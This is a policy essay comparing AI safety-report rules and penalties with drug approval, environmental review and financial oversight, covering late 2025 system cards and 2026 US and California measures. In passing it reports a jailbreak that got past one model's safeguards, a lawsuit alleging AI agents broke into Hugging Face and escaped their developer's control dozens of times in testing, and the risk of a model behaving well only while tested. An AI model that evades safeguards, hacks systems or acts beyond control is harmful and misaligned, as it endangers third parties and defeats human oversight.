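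Drug trials provide the best evidence that a large fine may achieve little. A 2007 law requires sponsors to post the results of many trials on a public website, generally within a year of completion, and allows fines that had reached about $12,000 a day by 2020. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018, a few months after the first of these deadlines, and the FDA had not imposed any fines.

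The design of the fine is partly to blame. The daily fine starts only 30 days after the FDA notifies the sponsor, so a sponsor that is never notified owes no daily fine. The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021. By then, most sponsors that had received an informal warning letter had complied, which suggests that sending these letters regularly might achieve more than a large fine that sponsors don't expect to pay.

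In the study, companies reported results on time more often than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did so much more often than those with few. Large AI developers also have compliance staff, so they would probably publish on time more often than the average sponsor. But they may have a stronger reason to disclose late, because an unfinished system card may be the only thing holding up a launch, whereas trial results describe finished work.

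Many people sue over environmental reviews, but courts take years to decide the cases. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). Agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the agency's approval and the end of the appeal. The sample leaves out disputes that ended before an appeal, which were presumably shorter. But even a remedy that took a quarter as long would often arrive after an AI developer had replaced the model.

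### Penalties under the AI laws

| Law | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Private suits under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Only by employees who suffer retaliation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general | None |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Same as New York | Attorney general | None |
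| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None |

In all three states, a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish a required document, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the act creates no private right to sue. After notice and a hearing, New York's new AI office can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal in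 November.

In AGORA's archived text of SB 53, the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company whose model crosses the computing threshold must publish a basic report and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no penalty for breaking either rule. The act also doesn't specify whether each day of delay is a new violation. The maximum penalty for a report that is 60 days late could therefore be $1 million or $60 million, depending on whether a court counts one violation or 60.

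California's attorney general will often learn of a violation only from an insider. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing employees who report one, but it protects only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee can sue and ask for a quick injunction. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers may remove secrets from their published documents but must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two versions.

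The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and are much stronger. It can fine developers, including for false answers to its questions, and can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September. The article also describes a US Senate bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, which would settle the question SB 53 leaves open about delay.

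### Accusations and lawsuits in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the same date as its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), so nobody claimed the report was late. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, instead accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework.

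GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage by any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had found no such ability in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability.

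OpenAI had explained its reading in the system card it published on the day of release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand, and this seems right even if OpenAI's reading was correct. A company that interprets its own promise only when acting on it leaves outsiders no time to object. SB 53 makes this easier by giving companies 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks.

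The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 so far. The state's largest AI safety case, against OpenAI, relies mainly on older law. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued on 16 November.

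The California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and learned of the Hugging Face hack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that every major AI lab faces the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

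The older laws let the attorney general seek an injunction against a developer, whereas SB 53 lets the office seek only civil penalties. Penalties under the older laws can also be large. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. However, the law covers deception better than it covers a failure to disclose, and the state must still prove its case in court.

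Private groups are trying the same route. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organization diverts to fight the practice can count, so the groups may meet this requirement. But halting development at five companies is a far larger remedy than making one of them publish a missing report, and a judge would need correspondingly strong evidence.

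Florida's case looks more like a failure-to-warn suit. The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If courts accept such claims, a developer could be liable for leaving a danger out of its system card even where the state AI laws set no penalty.

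### The fine compared with a week's revenue

Suppose a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 5%, and the developer releases it a week before its safety report is ready. The table compares the extra revenue, before subtracting the cost of serving customers, with the highest possible fine for one violation.

| Developer's annual revenue | Extra revenue from the week | State fine, first violation | State fine, later violation | EU fine |
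|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $3 million | €15 million |
| $50 billion | $48 million | $1 million | $3 million | $1.5 billion |

The state fine exceeds the gain for a company barely large enough for the penalties to apply. For the larger company, even the $3 million fine would equal only about 6% of its $48 million gain. Counting each day as a separate violation would raise New York's maximum to $19 million for the week, still well below that gain. The EU's maximum would outweigh the gain even if the company thought it had only a 4% chance of paying that maximum.

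Few developers would openly skip a report, since the violation would be obvious and embarrassing, but more might publish a thin one on time. The attorney general would then have to prove that its summaries were inadequate, and SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail for them.

### Remedies that could transfer to AI

Blocking deployment would be the strongest remedy, but timing is crucial. Courts found that Telegram had probably broken the law and that the Army Corps had broken it. Telegram had to stop because it had not yet delivered anything, while the pipeline was allowed to keep running, partly because it was already in operation. An AI law could prohibit release until the developer has filed its report, and require a few days' notice of the launch. Without notice, the state would often learn of a missing report only after people had started using the model.

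The block should be automatic only when the report is missing or omits a required item, which an official can check in an hour. GPT-5.3-Codex had a system card, and the dispute was about the meaning of a sentence in another document. A judge should decide disputes like that quickly, and before release if the developer plans to publish the weights.

If a hosted model is already in use, cutting everyone off could hurt customers such as hospitals. A court could instead bar the developer from taking new customers, or order it to restore the previous version, until it finishes the report. Governor Gavin Newsom announced a proposal on 18 November that would give California emergency shutdown authority over AI (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). That power suits a model that is causing damage, but it seems excessive when a developer is only late with a document.

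Losing access to a fast track is a milder penalty that could also take effect without a lawsuit. The trial-reporting study is a good reason to prefer this penalty to a fine, because the penalty does not depend on a busy agency deciding to act. But it requires a slower ordinary procedure to send developers back to, and none of the three states has one.

Refunds would tie the penalty to a developer's revenue, whereas a flat fine can be small relative to what a large company earns. If a developer released a model without its report, business customers could cancel their contracts and recover what they had paid for the model before the report appeared. If the report was two weeks late and the developer earned $40 million from the model in that time, it could owe up to $40 million in refunds. As under section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act, customers would not have to prove harm.

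The comparison with shares is imperfect, because an investor returns the shares but a customer cannot return two weeks of finished work. Some customers would get a windfall, and some would look for trivial defects to claim one. Limiting refunds to cases where a report is missing or lacks a required section would prevent most of this. People who use the model for free would have nothing to recover, so the state might also need the power to take the developer's profits, as California now requests in its suit against OpenAI.

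Refunds also don't help outsiders such as Hugging Face, but failure-to-warn suits can. SB 53 leaves other legal claims intact, so a hospital that lost its records to an AI-assisted attack could already try to sue the developer for negligence. The hospital would have to show that a known weakness in the model contributed to the attack, and the developer holds most of the evidence. A legislature could require the developer to prove that the undisclosed weakness played no part if the required report was missing.

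## 2018 to 2025: first comparisons with AI, and late safety reports

Researchers proposed adapting environmental review and drug approval to AI years before any law required developers to publish a safety report when they released a model. In the meantime, developers decided when to publish, and in 2025 several released prominent models weeks before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one.

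### Environmental review as a model

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report for the AI Now Institute, adapted the environmental impact statement to software that helps public agencies decide, for example, which defendants to release or where to send police. An agency would list the systems it used or planned to acquire, assess their effects on the people concerned, and explain how outside researchers could examine them. The public could comment on the assessment and go to court if it was inadequate. The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

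As under NEPA, the agency would have to finish its assessment before committing itself. Until it signs a contract, it can still insist that the seller waive trade-secret claims that would block outside review. But a rule tied to contracts alone would miss some systems. The data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted agencies to assess every system before using it, however they had obtained it.

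Their proposal does not cover a company that releases a model to the public, because it depends on a government agency making a decision. *Assembling Accountability*, published in 2021 by the research institute Data & Society, compares five kinds of impact assessment, including environmental and privacy reviews, and identifies ten components that they share. These include the "catalyzing event" that triggers an assessment and the time frame for completing it.

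If the trigger for an assessment exempts broad categories, organizations will rearrange their activities to qualify. An assessment may also come before anyone has settled a system's important features, or so late that it can only inform the next system. Data & Society also argues that voluntary transparency is not accountability, because the organization that makes the decisions also judges them.

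Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, treated environmental statements mainly as a warning. They argued that agencies had assessed effects piecemeal and that the statements had often become justifications for projects. In their view, model cards repeat the mistake of describing a system at a single moment. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, for instance, combined several models that responded to one another and to users' feedback, so separate model cards would have described little of how the whole system worked.

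They preferred a document in which designers record what they expect a system to do, compare that with what it does after release, and log every change. This would help with outdated system cards, but it would not settle how much a developer must publish at release. A developer that can add more later may be tempted to start with very little.

### Where drug approval fits AI badly

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) went further and recommended that regulators approve the most capable models before sale. It drew on interviews with 20 experts and compared these models mainly with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. Developers would notify regulators of large training runs and would have to prove, with help from outside auditors, that a model was safe enough. The institute acknowledged that the FDA judges products in narrow settings, that compliance costs could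 favor large companies, and that regulators might depend too heavily on industry expertise.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined such proposals in more detail. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, also led the disputed research on drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. A duty to report test results, such as the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, does not qualify because the regulator has no veto. A license that does not depend on testing does not qualify either.

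Tests backed by a veto affect companies long before the regulator makes a decision. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than they need to convince themselves. Drug makers also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge its next drug.

This works for drugs because the FDA can identify the product, the company and the trials, and because insurers and doctors make it hard to sell a medicine in secret. Scientists also know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI meets these conditions poorly.

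Defining the product is harder for an AI model than for a drug, since a developer or customer can change what a model does by retraining it or connecting it to other software. Evidence is also harder to accumulate. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but an incident involving one version of a model may reveal little about another. Approval at release could also come too late, because thieves could steal the weights of an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually does no harm in storage. A regulator might therefore need to approve the training run itself.

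Testing is also less informative when nobody knows what to test for. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. With AI, people may be unable even to list the events. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined, much as financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well only while people are testing it.

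A dangerous drug mostly injures the patients who take it, but a model that helped someone create a contagious disease could endanger people everywhere. One country's approval rule would give them limited protection if developers could work in a less strict country. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs.

Enforcement is the remaining difficulty. By one count, US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing comparable. Even drug companies often fail to keep their promises after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies. But frontier training takes so much computing power that data-center operators could probably detect it, and few companies can afford it.

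Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval rules for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, and later rules drew on decades of progress in pharmacology and statistics. Regulators could similarly learn what to measure in AI from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning gradually is risky when recovery from the worst accidents may be impossible.

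Their argument about uncertainty still seems sound, given that Anthropic failed to foresee the break-ins of 2026. But it is a stronger argument against requiring approval than against requiring disclosure, because a developer can publish test results before anyone agrees on what result is acceptable. The problem of defining the product affects both kinds of rule. For example, a deadline for a safety report achieves little if the developer can deny that it has released a new model.

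### Four releases in 2025

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google and other developers promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for major models more powerful than any then available. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list this and two later pledges, including one that developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI joined the Seoul pledge but not the White House one. Neither pledge gave a date by which a report was due, and no law yet set one when these four products came out:

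| Product | Release in 2025 | Safety report | Developer's explanation | Critics' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February, 23 days later | It had tested the product before launch | Reports should keep pace with releases |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Six pages in mid-April, about three weeks later; a longer report in late June | The release was "experimental" | The public could already use it |
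| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | It was "not a frontier model" | Better performance makes a report more necessary |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | By 20 August, at most 42 days later | None; an adviser said that xAI had run tests | The omission was "reckless" |

OpenAI first released deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the system card when it extended the tool to cheaper plans. A gradual launch is sensible, but the first subscribers had the same reasons as later ones to want the safety results.

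Google told TechCrunch that it would publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro once the model was generally available. But within a week of the launch, it had opened the "experimental" version to every user of its Gemini app. The label reflected Google's confidence in the product rather than the number of people exposed to it, and it delayed the report much as splitting a project into segments can delay an environmental review.

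That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its reports on a set timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

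OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 was stronger. It argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which it released two days later with a system card, outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. In May, it also posted results from its standard safety tests on a web page. The White House pledge covered only models that advanced the state of the art, so OpenAI arguably kept its word. But under this reading, a company with a stronger model could release any number of weaker ones without a report, even if each was more dangerous than anything its customers had used a year earlier.

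The longest delay was for Grok 4. At the launch, Musk called the model "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The next day, Willison (2025) pointed out that it had no model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, could not get the company to say whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but did not give the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the company's conduct "reckless".

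xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the consumer version scored 71% on text questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22% for human experts. The company judged the overall risk of misuse to be low, partly because it had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. It did not say when it added them, so readers cannot tell whether they were in place on 9 July.

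A distributor can sometimes supply information that a developer leaves out. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for its cloud customers, warns that the company found the model less aligned than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way. The warning helps only customers who buy from that distributor.

These four cases do not show the typical delay, because journalists wrote about them for being late or missing and rarely cover reports that arrive on time. OpenAI published its system card for o3 on the day of release, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Estimating the typical delay would require dates for every frontier release of the period and a consistent way of treating previews.

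### From pledges to a legal deadline

California was already looking for a new approach after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, in September 2024 and asked three academics and policy experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the resulting recommendations on 17 June 2025. It did not endorse any bill, but favored a "trust but verify" approach in which developers disclose what they know and independent evaluators can check it.

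Bommasani and colleagues take their historical examples from companies that knew more than the public. Oil companies' own scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately while the industry publicly stressed the uncertainty. The researchers found that voluntary pledges had left important gaps in AI, though they do not accuse AI developers of similar motives. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects on society.

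They also used two of the late reports to show that the dangers had grown since the veto. OpenAI had warned in its system card for deep research that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Policymakers needed this kind of evidence, but they could not read either report when the products came out.

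On 9 July 2025, the day xAI released Grok 4, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to require safety reports from large developers. He said the new provisions drew on the expert report. The bill Newsom signed in September required the reports no later than deployment. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that developers had begun publishing safety information voluntarily, but considered their reporting too inconsistent. The late reports probably strengthened that case, though there is no direct evidence that any single release changed a vote. After Google's delay in April, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to impose requirements if developers kept breaking their promises.

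The statute leaves less room for a developer to claim that a model is "not a frontier model" than to claim that it is "experimental". Its computing threshold applies even if the same company sells a better model. A developer could still call a model experimental and invoke the exemption for evaluation, but that argument would be weak if anyone could use the model through an app.

At least one company seems to have changed its disclosure practices. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day the model came out and six weeks before SB 53 took effect. In December, xAI (2025) published a safety framework that it described as complying with the California law. Criticism of Grok 4 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August, may have contributed to the change.

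### GPT-5.4 Pro and the question of variants

On 5 March 2026, two months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro. The system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) criticized the omission but later added a correction. Pro is probably the same underlying model, with extra software that runs it several times and selects the best answer. OpenAI had released such versions without their own cards since o3-pro in 2025.

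If the correction is right, OpenAI may not have been required to issue a separate report, because running an unchanged model for longer arguably makes it neither new nor substantially modified. A reader of the post also argued in OpenAI's defense that anyone could build similar software around the ordinary version, so a developer that has shown the ordinary version to be safe when used that way has already covered Pro.

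That defense works only if the tests of the ordinary version accounted for Pro's extra computing. OpenAI charges more for Pro because it performs better, and it could also perform better at dangerous tasks. When OpenAI tested GPT-5, it ran its biology tests on the Pro version too, because the ordinary one was close to a risk threshold and more computing could raise the score. Mahajan discovered by accident that GPT-5.2 Pro did considerably better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on a biology test, after spending $6,000 of the co-author's computing budget running the test on Pro instead of Thinking. The two could find no published safety results to compare with Pro's score.

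A second full system card would be excessive if the underlying model is the same. The law could instead require the main report to include dangerous-capability results for the most powerful version the developer plans to sell. A later version that used more computing power would then need only a short supplement with new scores, whether or not the developer called it a new model.

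## 2026: review before release and the dispute over precedents

In April 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington, who feared that criminals would use such models to find software flaws before anyone fixed them. Over the next seven months, the Trump administration considered ideas from drug approval and the self-regulation of stockbrokers, and used export controls to take two models off the market.

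### From "proven safe" to 30 days of access

In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon softened this position, according to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles said the government was not in the business of picking winners and losers. Later that month, the White House invited AI executives to the signing of a draft order, then abruptly postponed the signing, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

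On 2 June, President Trump signed an order nearly identical to the May draft. The main change was how long the government could have early access to a model. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order set a maximum of 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

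1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It covers only cyber risks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

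The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, although many press reports described the period as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the public must wait after the partners get the model.

### Nineteen days off the market

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most capable models. The ban included those inside the United States, even Anthropic employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

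Officials gave no specific reason in their letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed they were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak.

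The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. But the officials who received the jailbreak report had not taken part in those tests, according to *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon. It also cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security.

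Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Fable returned with new safeguards that limited what it could do. The government never explained what had made the model safe enough.

Early disclosure to the government did not prevent the disruption, because no procedure required officials to decide anything before launch. A 19-day delay before launch would have harmed customers much less than a sudden withdrawal, since they would not yet have built their work around the models. A review before launch might still have missed the jailbreak. Government, private and in-house testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

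Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company got what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### An unpublished framework and a stalled regulator

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Officials had shown a preview to large developers but left out most open-source ones, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

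The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November, the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Meanwhile, the administration considered creating a permanent reviewer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that oversees stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision.

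Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan on 14 July. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls the FINRA model reasonable but identifies several problems with applying it to AI. Developers would pay for their own evaluation, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. An AI evaluator would also quickly collect many national security secrets, which FINRA examinations have never produced, and become a target for spies. Finally, there is no settled science of testing frontier models.

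That last problem seems the most serious. FINRA mostly checks brokers' conduct against existing rules, but an AI body would have to decide what to measure while it was reviewing models. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, a Roosevelt Institute article, Steele (2026) argues from financial history that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

The administration circulated a draft order to create such a body, but the effort stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September, AI companies instead signed a White House safety pact that contained no penalties and left enforcement to the companies (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026).

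### California's November recommendations

Governor Newsom convened four outside experts under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he issued in September. The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the main ones:

- The state, rather than each company, should set minimum safety standards for all AI companies.
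- Independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models.
- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement.

Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This makes it closer to a product recall than to drug approval, and it would be of little use against model weights that have already been downloaded. Testing during training could catch a danger earlier, but only if someone has the power to act on a bad result.

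Newsom asked Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Less than three weeks later, legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27, which overlap with the recommendations.

### Telling the government or telling the public

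| Arrangement | When developers disclose | Who learns | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Federal agencies, in confidence | None in the order; export controls in practice |
| Hassabis's plan | Up to 30 days before release | Industry-funded standards body | None at first; review later becomes a condition of release |
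| SB 53 transparency report | By deployment | Public | None |
| California's recommendations | During training, development and deployment | Independent testers and the state | Emergency shutdown |

Private disclosure keeps dangerous details from attackers and gives officials time to repair government systems. The June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to other important software.

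But a hospital cannot protect itself with information that only the NSA has. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because of the evidence or because they disliked the company. In June it was hard not to suspect dislike, since Anthropic and the Defense Department had been fighting for months over the military's use of Claude.

Like the federal AI framework, California and the SEC keep some information secret. California keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidential, and the SEC read Anthropic's draft prospectus in private for almost five months. But the SEC's rules were public from the start, investors received the prospectus before the sale, and the agency normally releases its correspondence afterward. The federal AI framework has no public counterpart to any of these. The government could publish the procedure, the deadlines and its reasons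 for each decision while keeping the test questions secret.

### The case for mandatory vetting

Sexton wants Congress to require an independent assessment, before every frontier launch, of whether the model is safe to release. A model that failed could not go on sale. He cites cars, medicines and nuclear power as products the United States already vets.

These precedents differ more than he suggests. Drug makers and reactor operators need permission, but American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. The safety regulator mostly acts later, through spot checks and recalls. Cars are therefore a better precedent for something like California's recommendations than for vetting.

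Sexton's argument assumes that some harm from AI would be irreversible and that reviewers could recognize the models likely to cause it. The first assumption is well supported, especially for released weights. The second is weaker, partly because, as Carpenter and Ezell argued, regulators would struggle to define the product. The Fable case also raises the problem of what standard to apply. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, almost no new frontier model could be released.

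Supporters of vetting could reply that reviewers need only assess how much more a particular version of a model helps with a short list of dangerous activities than models already on the market do, and how much effort it takes to defeat its safeguards. This is more manageable than proving the model safe in every use. But the comparison would need a fixed baseline, because otherwise each model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass.

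One of the two possible reviewers Sexton considers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office. It could easily consult classified evidence, but its budget is only $15 million, and he wants at least $100 million a year. He concedes that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act, and that a president could misuse a government reviewer's power.

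The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would instead license private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. The auditors would also depend on fees from the companies they audit.

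He adds that any decision to block a model should be time-limited, which could make his proposal milder than it first appears. If a block expired unless the reviewer justified renewing it, the rule would resemble the 1938 drug law, under which officials could postpone a sale but could not prevent it by doing nothing.

### The case against approval

Castro, writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, calls the comparison between AI models and drugs "fundamentally misplaced". He thinks they are more like software, publishing or speech. American law generally lets people publish first and punishes fraud or defamation afterward.

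That approach works when the harm is limited and the victim can find someone to hold responsible. A person who is libeled can sue a known newspaper, but a hospital attacked by anonymous criminals abroad may have nobody to sue except the model's developer, and the hospital would struggle to prove that the attack would have failed without the model. The analogy with speech is also weaker for a program that can break into a computer by itself than for an essay explaining how to do so.

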